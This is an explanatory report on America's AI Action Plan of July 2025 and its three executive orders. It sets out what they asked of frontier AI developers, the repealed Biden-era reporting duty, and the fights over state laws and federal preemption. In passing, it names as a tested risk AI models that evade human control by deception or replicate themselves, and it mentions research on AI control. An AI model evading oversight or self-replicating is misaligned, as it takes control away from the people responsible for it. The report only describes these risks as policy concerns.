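# What America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked of frontier AI developers

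## The plan, the three orders signed with it, and their legal force

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), in full *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, sets out the second Trump administration's policy on how the federal government should promote artificial intelligence. The White House published the 23-page document on 23 July 2025, and on the same day President Trump signed three executive orders that put parts of it into effect. Its core is a set of more than 90 "recommended policy actions", each a task for one or more federal agencies, such as reviewing a regulation, funding a laboratory, convening a meeting or testing a model. None of them is an instruction to a company, but many concern companies, and some bear directly on the few firms that build the most capable AI systems.

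Those firms are the frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Training sets a model's weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output, and anyone who has them can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and modify. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, for instance whether it can find exploitable flaws in software.

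Within the government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for much of that testing. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates advanced American and foreign models and makes voluntary agreements with AI companies. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured and renamed it in June 2025, according to *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), the House Science Committee's briefing paper for a hearing on the plan.

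### The reporting duty that Trump repealed

Before 2025, the largest developers had a federal duty specific to AI under Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In section 4.2, President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, and told the Commerce Secretary to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model with broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could with easy modification, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples were making it easier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception.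 A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to the version that customers used.

Companies had to report their current and planned training runs and how they protected those runs against sophisticated attackers. They had to state who owned and held the model weights and how the weights were protected. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until NIST wrote guidance for these tests, companies had to share the results of whatever red-team testing they had already done on biological weapons, software exploits, attempts to influence events and a model's ability to replicate itself.

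Biden left the technical threshold to the Commerce Department and set a provisional one. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report it. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, connected by network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

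These were only duties to inform, and Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department no power to license a model or stop its release. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a lasting version, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a regulation that would cover both models and computing clusters.

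Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). His letter to the Speaker of the House, printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), attributes the repeal to that order, though commentators sometimes credit the AI order he signed three days later. In the later order, Trump told three advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered his new policy, so far as the law allowed.

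In the plan, the White House wrote that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". It was predicting later regulation, since the duty in section 4.2 of the order was to disclose information. Repealing the order did not change the underlying statute, the Defense Production Act. The plan mentions the Act in one recommendation, on manufacturing, as one of several authorities agencies could use to invest in new production technology. The plan does not propose using the Act to obtain information from AI developers.

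### From an order in January to a plan in July

The plan originated in the second order, Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order's one-sentence policy statement commits the United States to sustaining and enhancing its global dominance in AI to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for achieving that policy.

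The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), issued on 6 February on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), then invited anyone to propose priority actions in up to 15 pages by 15 March. Possible topics included chips, energy, open-source development, cybersecurity, safety standards, intellectual property and export controls. The plan's aim was already set. The notice says the plan will ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation", and it describes Biden's order as having hampered innovation in this way. The White House (2025) published the more than 10,000 replies in April.

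The House Science Committee states that the plan incorporates the public feedback. *AI in every home*, by two analysts at IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compares the replies with the plan more closely. The analysts counted about 755 replies from companies, nonprofits, academics and other organisations. Most of the rest, more than 9,000, came from private individuals, nearly all of whom were worried about AI developers training models on copyrighted work. The plan does not mention copyright. Many organisations had also asked for a national privacy law and some form of guardrail on high-risk uses of AI. The analysts found neither in the plan, but they did find the widely shared requests for AI education, more energy and data-centre capacity, and cooperation between government and industry.

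Other parts of the plan draw little from the comments. Few organisations had raised "woke AI", the administration's term for what it regards as ideological bias in AI systems, but the plan makes it a priority. The plan also goes further than the commenters did on export controls and the military's role in AI. On this evidence, the comments supported choices the administration was already inclined to make and otherwise had little visible effect.

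OSTP led the drafting and oversees the plan's implementation. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then a senior policy adviser at OSTP, as the main staff drafter. Three officials signed the plan, each holding one of the posts to which Trump had assigned it in January: Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP; David Sacks, the president's special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, who was also Secretary of State but, according to CSET's *Trump’s Plan for AI*, signed as national security adviser.

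The plan has three parts, called pillars. "Accelerate AI Innovation" is the longest, with fifteen headings that range from deregulation to deepfakes in court. "Build American AI Infrastructure" has eight, on data centres, the electricity grid, chip factories, the workforce and cybersecurity. "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security" has seven, including exports, export controls and biosecurity. Each heading has a paragraph or two of argument followed by recommended actions, many with a named lead agency.

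The recommendations that affect frontier developers are spread across all three pillars. The first includes federal purchasing and open-weight models, the second includes data-centre permits, and the third includes, near its end, the testing of frontier models for national security risks. The plan never defines "frontier", whereas Biden's order set a provisional numerical threshold. An agency that takes up one of these recommendations therefore has to decide for itself which models and companies the recommendation covers.

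### Who is bound, and by what

The plan has no legal force of its own. Its three signatories wrote that its objective was to "articulate policy recommendations that this Administration can deliver". IAPP's analysis describes it as an advisory document, like other major OSTP reports, that lacks the force of law and has no direct authority even over federal agencies. McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* also describes the plan's policy goals as nonbinding. Rubio put it a little more strongly in a White House (2025) press release, saying that the goals "set expectations for the Federal Government".

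Officials whom the president can dismiss at will have reason to follow the White House's expectations, but no legal duty to do so. The wording of the recommended actions ranges from "explore" and "consider" to "require" and "mandate", but even the strongest recommendations impose no legal requirements until an agency acts on them. The actions also have no completion dates, whereas Biden's order had told the Commerce Secretary to impose the reporting duty within 90 days.

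Agencies can still carry out much of the plan with powers and money they already have. The House Science Committee gives the example of automated laboratories that scientists operate remotely. The plan recommended investing in them, and the National Science Foundation opened a funding programme of up to $100 million.

An executive order has more legal force than the plan because it is a written instruction from the president that executive agencies must follow. It can direct how they use the powers and money that Congress has given them, but it cannot create new ones. Executive Order 14179 closes with clauses, common in such orders, that require agencies to carry it out consistently with existing law and within available funds. The clauses also state that the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so neither a company nor a group that wanted more oversight of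 AI could sue because an agency had neglected it.

The three orders of 23 July 2025 are of this kind:

- In Executive Order 14318, "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure", Trump told agencies to ease federal permitting for large data centres and to offer financial support for qualifying projects.
- In Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", he told agency heads to buy only large language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.
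- In Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack", he set up a programme through which the Commerce Department and others support the sale abroad of American chips, cloud services, models and applications.

All three orders affect an AI developer through a sale, a permit or help with an export deal that it may want from the government. A developer that wants none of these has no new duty under the orders. Federal funding works the same way. The plan recommends that institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, but this condition applies only to institutions that take federal research money.

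A statute can go further, because it can bind companies that have not asked the government for anything. Biden used the Defense Production Act this way, which is why his order put a duty on companies, though it was addressed to the Commerce Secretary, and the three orders of July 2025 did not. Because he imposed the duty by executive order, without Congress, a successor could quickly withdraw it the same way.

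Some recommendations depend on bodies that the White House does not fully control. The plan calls for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's past orders and consent decrees, which are settlements that bind individual companies, in order to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". IAPP notes that changing such a settlement is complicated and involves the courts. The White House also has limited power over state law. It had supported a moratorium on state AI regulation in the 2025 budget bill, but the attempt failed. The plan instead recommends that federal agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award discretionary funds. The analysts thought the administration could go no further without legislation.

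The Commerce Department has statutory power over companies' chip exports, but a draft rule named after the plan was withdrawn without changing any exporter's obligations. According to Business Today's *US Withdraws Proposed AI Chip Export Rule* (2026), which relays reporting by Reuters, a notice for the rule, titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", appeared on 26 February 2026 on the website of the White House office that reviews draft regulations. The department meant the rule to replace a Biden-era rule on chip exports from January 2025, and other agencies were reviewing the text. The notice disappeared on 14 March. A US official told reporters that the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft".

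## What the plan asked of a frontier developer, provision by provision

AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classifies the plan as applying primarily to the government rather than the private sector (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). But some of the recommended actions require a developer's help, and others would change what a developer can sell, build or export.

These provisions fall into four types. An invitation to cooperate takes effect only if the developer agrees to work with an agency. A condition of sale applies to companies that want the government as a customer. A duty on others binds, or would bind, parties such as DNA suppliers and chip exporters, and affects the developer indirectly. An offer is a benefit that a developer may use or ignore. Some rows in the table below combine closely related actions.

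| Provision | Lead agency | Operative verb | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models for national security risks | CAISI | "evaluate", "in partnership with" developers | Invitation |
| Protecting AI companies from hackers and insider theft | Defense, Homeland Security, CAISI, intelligence agencies | "collaborate", to "enable" | Invitation |
| Priority access to computing power in a national emergency | Defense | "prioritize" agreements | Invitation |
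| Standards for high-security data centres | Defense, intelligence agencies, National Security Council, NIST | "create", with industry | Invitation |
| Including AI in incident-response standards | NIST | "partner with" industry | Invitation |
| Sharing information on AI vulnerabilities | Defense, Homeland Security, Director of National Intelligence | "encourage" | Invitation |
| Researchers' access to companies' models, data and computing | None named | "partner with" companies | Invitation |
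| National AI standards for fields such as healthcare | NIST | "convene" | Invitation |
| Freedom from ideological bias in models the government buys | None named | "ensure" that it "only contracts with" compliant developers | Condition of sale |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders in federally funded research | None named | "require" | Duty on others |
| Data sharing among DNA suppliers on suspicious customers | OSTP | "convene" | Duty on others |
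| Location checks on advanced chips | Commerce, OSTP, National Security Council | "explore" | Duty on others |
| Monitoring of chip exports | Commerce | "establish" | Duty on others |
| Keeping foreign adversaries' technology out of AI infrastructure | None named | "prohibit", "ensure" | Duty on others |
| Removing federal rules that hinder AI | OSTP, Office of Management and Budget | "identify, revise, or repeal" | Offer |
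| Discouraging restrictive state AI rules | Office of Management and Budget, Federal Communications Commission | "consider", "limit", "evaluate" | Offer |
| Easing Federal Trade Commission investigations and orders | None named | "review", "seek to modify" | Offer |
| Adoption of open-weight models by smaller businesses | National Telecommunications and Information Administration | "convene" | Offer |
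| Test sites with lighter regulation | Regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration | "establish" | Offer |
| Access to frontier models for federal staff | None named | "mandate" | Offer |
| A shared system for agencies to choose models | General Services Administration | "create" | Offer |
| Faster environmental permits for data centres | None named | "establish", "expand", "expedite" | Offer |
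| Federal land for data centres | Agencies with large land holdings | "make available" | Offer |
| Faster grid connection for new power sources | None named | "prioritize" | Offer |
| Export packages of American chips, models and services | Commerce | "establish and operationalize" | Offer |
| Security warnings and guidance for companies | Homeland Security | "establish", "issue" | Offer |

Twelve of the 26 rows are offers, and only one is a condition of sale. A few of the offers also have conditions. Companies that use the test sites, for example, would have to commit to sharing their data and results openly.

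### What the verbs commit anyone to

The plan uses cooperative language when officials need something from a developer. CAISI's task is to evaluate frontier systems "in partnership with frontier AI developers". To guard against theft, the White House told agencies to work with leading American developers to "enable the private sector to actively protect AI innovations". No recommended action tells CAISI to obtain a model without its developer's consent. The law firm Steptoe (2025) expected the evaluations to bring no new regulatory requirements at first, and noted that CAISI cannot issue regulations.

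The plan also recommends that the Defense Department negotiate agreements with cloud providers and other operators of computing infrastructure, giving it priority access during a major conflict. CSET singled this out among the military items. A lab that rents computing from one of these providers could have to wait behind the military, even if the lab had signed no agreement itself.

Under the purchasing provision, officials are to update procurement guidelines so that the government "only contracts with" frontier language-model developers who keep their systems objective and free from "top-down ideological bias". A company that does not comply loses the sale, and no other provision aimed directly at developers has a stated consequence for noncompliance. The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) called the rule a new "regulatory hurdle" for companies that want to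 sell to the federal government.

The plan's wording, read literally, could cover everything a frontier developer makes. In Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump applied the rule to the models that agencies buy. He also wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace".

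The plan's strongest verbs, "require" and "mandate", apply to parties other than frontier developers. Two recommended actions begin with "require", both aimed at recipients of federal research money, and one begins with "mandate", aimed at federal agencies. The first "require" action would make researchers disclose certain datasets. The second is the DNA screening rule, which matters to AI developers because a person who got dangerous biological advice from a model might still have to order the material from a supplier. Screening orders would reduce the harm from a misused model without changing the model.

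A provision's verb is a poor guide to the legal power behind it, though. Location checks on chips have one of the weakest verbs in the table, "explore", but the Commerce Department can already bind exporters by regulation. Steptoe expected new export measures to come relatively quickly and carry civil and criminal penalties. It also expected any rules against foreign technology in data centres to come from Commerce, under its existing powers over information and communications technology. Such rules would directly bind any developer that built its own data centre.

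Eight rows have no lead agency, including the purchasing condition, the permits and the DNA rule. The three orders signed the same day filled some of these gaps. In Executive Order 14319, for instance, Trump directed the Office of Management and Budget to write the purchasing guidance. Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* noted that the orders set actors and timelines for parts of the plan, but found it unclear how agencies would carry out many other recommendations.

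### A model release in August 2025

Suppose an American lab planned to release a new model in late August 2025, a month after the White House published the plan. The lab had trained the model with more than 10²⁶ operations, enough to trigger the reporting duty under Biden's order, and would sell access while keeping the weights on its own servers.

Under the plan, the lab did not have to do anything before the release, such as notify an agency, submit the model for testing or wait for a reply. It still had to meet its other legal obligations, including those under state laws, export controls and any settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The White House had asked agencies to review some of these obligations, but the request did not suspend them.

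CAISI could invite the lab to have the model tested for its usefulness in cyberattacks and in making chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Security agencies could offer to help protect the weights. The White House did not specify when testing should happen. The blogger thezvi, in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, praised the testing provisions but asked how the government would make sure it tested models before release, and what it would do if it found something. The plan does not answer either question. If CAISI had found a serious danger in the lab's model, the lab would still have decided whether to delay the release.

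The lab had several benefits to look forward to, but few of them were ready in August:

- **Federal sales.** The White House wanted every federal employee whose work could benefit to have access to frontier language models, as far as practicable. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* read this as reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency's chief AI officer would have to justify withholding a model. The neutrality terms were not yet in force. The budget office had 120 days, until 20 November, to issue guidance, and agencies had to put the terms only into contracts they signed after that. For older contracts, agencies were to add the terms where practicable.
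- **Exports.** In Executive Order 14320, the Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 21 October, to set up the export programme. A model alone would not qualify. An industry consortium had to propose a whole package, including chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications.
- **Data centres.** Under Executive Order 14318, the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), a project could qualify for help if it added more than 100 megawatts of electrical load or had at least $500 million in committed capital spending. A new data centre could help the lab train or run later models, but would come too late for this one.

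If the lab had published the weights instead, it could have expected some help from the Commerce Department in encouraging smaller businesses to use open models. The White House wrote that the choice between an open and a closed release was "fundamentally up to the developer", and it attached no test or waiting period to either.

The lab faced no penalty if it declined to let CAISI test the model. None of the three orders makes a permit, a federal contract or export support depend on a CAISI evaluation. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary was also to launch the financial support for data centres and choose the export packages. Neither the plan nor the orders connect these decisions with testing, but a company that wanted the department's support could reasonably have worried about refusing a test.

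Government testers could still have evaluated the model if the lab had declined. The plan also recommends that CAISI assess the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems", without mentioning partnership, and an agency could buy access once the model was on sale. Refusing would have denied CAISI early access and any inside information the lab chose not to publish.

A developer that refused the neutrality terms of the purchasing condition could expect to lose new federal contracts for language models, but only once the guidance was out. A developer that accepted the terms and then broke them would have a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the agency then ended the contract, the developer would have to pay to remove its system.

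### What the plan leaves out

The plan does not include a licence requirement for training or releasing a model. The permits it covers are for buildings, power and water. It also sets no compute threshold, meaning an amount of computation above which special rules apply. The order on data centres sets thresholds in megawatts and dollars, but projects above them become eligible for help.

The plan contains no replacement for the reporting duty in Biden's order. The White House asked intelligence agencies, CAISI and others to collect and distribute intelligence on "foreign frontier AI projects", but relied on developers' cooperation for information about American projects.

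The plan's section on AI incident response does not require developers to tell anyone when their systems fail or cause harm. It directs agencies to update their own response playbooks and NIST to work with industry on standards for response teams. It also asks officials to share AI vulnerabilities they know of with private companies, but it only encourages companies to share such information with the government.

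The White House did not propose to make developers liable for harm their models cause. Apart from the name of an environmental statute, the word "liability" appears only in the recommendation to review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations for "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". The White House did write that regulators should, "over time", explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI systems. Steptoe thought voluntary tests could eventually lead to regulation this way. That sentence is part of the argument for better evaluations, and no recommended action assigns the job to anyone.

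The plan left out some things the companies wanted. It does not address whether training on copyrighted data counts as "fair use", an omission that Georgetown Law's *Trump Administration Unveils AI Action Plan* called a surprising snub to the AI industry. CSET noted that the plan also does not address immigration, although many public comments, including Google's, had stressed the importance of foreign talent.

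The plan never uses the terms "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI at least as competent as humans at most cognitive tasks) or "superintelligence" (AI that exceeds human intelligence). Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* found that the document "conspicuously avoids" discussing AGI. Pethokoukis (2025), in *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, credited the administration with being honest that it had written a plan for international competition, not for a world of superintelligence.

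Thezvi thought the drafters were preparing for AGI as best they could without saying so. The plan gives this some support. It calls for research on interpretability (explaining why a model produces a given output) and on AI control. It also says that data centres handling the government's most sensitive data must withstand attacks by the most capable states, partly because of the "vastly expanded capabilities" AI could have in future. But its stated reason for the interpretability and control research is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other fields where lives are at stake. Insurance Journal's *'AI Action Plan' Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) called that research commendable but far from enough. It argued that the government should pay for work on understanding more capable systems, because developers earn more by building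 them.

The omission also affects what CAISI would test for. The plan lists cyberattacks, weapons and "novel security vulnerabilities" as the risks of frontier models. Biden's order had also covered models that could evade human control through deception. CAISI was still free to look for such behaviour in American models, but the White House did not ask it to.

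## The administration's case for fewer rules

Senior officials had argued since the start of Trump's second term that excessive regulation could harm the AI industry, and the White House left licences, reporting duties and new liability out of the plan for that reason. Vice President JD Vance made this argument to other governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump repealed Biden's order. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He said the action plan, then still in preparation, would avoid an "overly precautionary regulatory regime".

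### From a race with China to lighter rules

The argument starts from competition with China. In the plan's introduction, the White House compared the AI race to the space race and wrote that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. At a September 2025 hearing, published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), Kratsios said most countries were still looking for ways to adopt AI and had not settled on a standard. If America did not become that standard, he said, developers abroad would adapt an adversary's models and run them on an adversary's chips. He had seen something similar in Trump's first term, when American officials struggled to persuade other governments to choose Western telecoms equipment over that of China's Huawei.

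Officials credit private companies with the American lead. Vance said it was "no accident" that the United States was developing the most advanced AI, because an open regulatory environment had encouraged companies to experiment and invest. He expected the United States to receive over half of the roughly $700 billion that the world would spend on AI in 2028. Senator Ted Budd, who chaired the September hearing, contrasted the American approach with China's practice of directing capital to favoured firms. He said this practice might have worked for electric cars and solar panels but might not work in a field that changes as fast as AI.

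On this view, rules slow the whole industry and protect its largest companies. Vance cited the European Union's data protection law, which he said had imposed endless compliance costs on smaller firms and led some to block European users. At a House hearing in January 2026 (transcript in Lima-Strong, 2026), Kratsios applied the same reasoning to American states, saying that the companies best able to work within a "patchwork" of state laws were the "deep-pocketed large, Big Tech companies". Outside supporters agree. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, quoted the line "paperwork favors the powerful" to a House committee.

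The case for fewer rules still includes a role for government. Senator Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee's chairman, said that judges were already applying consumer protection, negligence and copyright law to AI, and that using AI would not make illegal conduct legal. Sacks, in his statement on the plan's release, said the country must avoid "Orwellian uses of AI". The White House wrote that preventing misuse and theft, and watching for unforeseen risks, would take "constant vigilance". For frontier models, it left most of that work to the voluntary partnerships with developers.

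### What the argument assumes

How much risk to accept in exchange for speed is a question of values, but several other steps in the administration's case are factual claims that evidence could support or undermine.

One argument for fewer rules was that the American lead in AI was shrinking. Kratsios said at both hearings that the lead had been comfortable in 2020 and that the gap had begun to close significantly by 2024, but his prepared statements offered no measure of it. Even if he was right, federal AI rules are an unlikely cause. Biden signed his order only in October 2023, and it mainly required frontier developers to provide information. Vance also credited the American lead to an open regulatory environment that had lasted through most of those years. Together, the two claims support keeping regulation light better than they support the view that existing federal rules had already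 done damage.

Vance's explanation of the lead is hard to test because, besides having different rules from Europe, the United States has deeper capital markets and the leading designers of AI chips.

The claim about incumbents holds only for rules that apply to large and small firms alike, since a fixed legal cost weighs more heavily on a small firm. Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations exempted nearly every start-up, and the state laws aimed at frontier developers have similar thresholds, so their costs fall on the largest companies.

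### The search for federal rules to remove

The plan recommends that the Office of Science and Technology Policy ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI. It also recommends that the Office of Management and Budget work with all agencies to revise or repeal regulations, guidance documents, policy statements and interagency agreements that hinder AI.

OSTP issued its call for comments in late September 2025. In written testimony the following January, Kratsios (2026) said that his office was working with industry and the public to relieve innovators of "undue regulatory burdens". The testimony does not name any regulation that an agency had repealed as a result. There were few rules left to remove for frontier developers, since Trump had already revoked the one federal reporting duty written for them. The search for burdensome rules matters more to companies that use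 AI in heavily regulated fields, such as medicine or aviation.

Cruz proposed a more direct route for those companies in his Sandbox Act, which he announced at the September hearing. It would let a developer or user of AI ask for a waiver from a federal regulation that stood in its way. The government could grant the waiver for two years under a written agreement that made the company responsible for reducing risks to health and consumers. Kratsios supported the idea and said that a similar programme for drones in Trump's first term had supplied the data for a new aviation rule.

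The plan's proposed review of past Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cases has already had one result. In December 2025 the FTC cited the plan in reopening and setting aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing assistant. Under Biden, the commission had alleged that subscribers could use Rytr's tool to produce detailed customer reviews unrelated to their own input. The order had barred the company from selling a review-generating service. The commission could undo the order without going to a judge because it was the commission's own administrative order.

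Rytr is far from the frontier, but the legal theory in the case could have affected companies closer to it. The FTC had pursued the supplier of a tool because customers could use it to deceive people, which is true of almost any general-purpose model. Dropping the order made the commission less likely to treat a model's capacity for misuse as an offence in itself.

### State laws and the word "prudent"

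The federal government had few AI rules of its own to remove, so the argument over deregulation shifted to state laws. America's AI Action Plan says that federal AI money should not go to states with "burdensome" AI regulations, but that states should remain free to pass "prudent laws" that do not hold innovation back too much. The plan does not explain how to tell a prudent law from a burdensome one.

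The recommended actions are narrower than that language suggests. The plan recommends that agencies with discretionary AI funds limit a state's funding if its AI rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding". A state law requiring OpenAI to publish a safety plan, for example, would seldom stop a grant for AI training from working. The plan also recommends that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934, which covers telephone, broadcasting and other communications services.

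Trump went much further than the plan on 11 December 2025 in Executive Order 14365. He directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the federal broadband money. The plan would have had agencies consider whether a state's rules undermined a particular grant, but under the order a state could lose broadband money because officials disliked its AI law, even if the law had nothing to do with broadband. Trump also told the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws.

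Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can preempt state laws by statute, and agencies can sometimes do so through regulations that a statute authorises. An executive order cannot do so by itself. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, called the December order unconstitutional because the administration, rather than Congress, would decide which state laws were too burdensome. Some Republicans shared her doubts about the president's power. She quoted Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, as saying that an executive order could not preempt state legislation.

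Utah's HB 286, sponsored by Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia, soon tested the "prudent laws" caveat. The bill would have required the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it failed in the Senate. The White House's refusal to consider amending a bill that mainly required disclosure suggests that the caveat offered states little protection. The dispute did not stop Fiefia from beating a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

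Colorado also scaled back its AI law amid federal pressure. The state's 2024 AI Act dealt mainly with automated decisions in areas such as jobs and loans, not with the training of frontier models. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notices to the people affected. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but the legislature had already postponed the original law in 2025.

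In July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law. At the end of November it was still unclear whether a court would accept the FTC's theory.

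### Preemption in Congress

Only Congress could securely override state AI laws, as the administration wanted, and it had not done so by December 2026. A ten-year moratorium on those laws failed in 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In March 2026 the White House tried again with a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

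In June, two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, then sought a compromise with a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also have written existing federal AI programmes into statute, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected that technology companies would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court. Fiefia, who signed the letter, later called three years "a lifetime in AI".

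Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still enforce their general laws, protect minors, regulate the businesses that use AI and set terms for their own purchases.

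After Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, Trahan began rewriting the bill to preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one, an approach called floor preemption. She might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Floor preemption would give every state a minimum standard, but developers would still have to meet the stricter rules of any state that went further. It would therefore not resolve the administration's objection to a patchwork of state laws.

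### What the states require

California and New York passed laws regulating frontier developers despite the campaign against state rules. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 two months after the White House published the plan. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December, the same month as Trump's order. A bill resembling both laws failed in Utah.

| Measure | Main target | Principal duties | Status |
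|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
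| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish safety protocols; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Utah HB 286 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year | Publish a safety plan and, for widely used chatbots that minors could reach, a child protection plan; report incidents within 15 days; give whistleblowers a right to sue | Died in the state Senate in 2026 |

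Like Biden's reporting duty, these measures require disclosure, and none of them makes a developer wait for an official to approve a release. But they require developers to publish some of what Biden's order had them report only to the Commerce Department.

Other states have passed broader laws. Connecticut enacted SB 5 in 2026, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, asked the governor to veto it.

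### Do state rules slow frontier developers?

The best-known figure for the cost of state rules comes from the CCIA, which estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the group's assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers businesses throughout the economy that use AI, so it cannot show whether a state law delays the training or release of a frontier model.

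The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. That is a lot of legislation for a nationwide company to follow, but the count covers AI laws in general, and only a few states have passed laws specifically for frontier developers.

Matt Schruers, who heads the CCIA, gave a more concrete example of conflict at a December 2026 panel covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could collect or keep to do so. He also warned that states could define AI products differently, and that some services might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult. These are real problems for consumer services, especially small ones. No comparable conflict is visible in the California and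 New York laws, because a developer can comply with both.

A large developer that discovered a serious safety incident in 2027, with no immediate danger to life, would have 72 hours to tell New York and 15 days to tell California. If Utah had passed HB 286, the developer would have had to report to a third office within 15 days. It could write one account within 72 hours and adapt it for each state. Lawyers would have to check the duplicated work, but the deadlines start after the incident and would not delay the next model.

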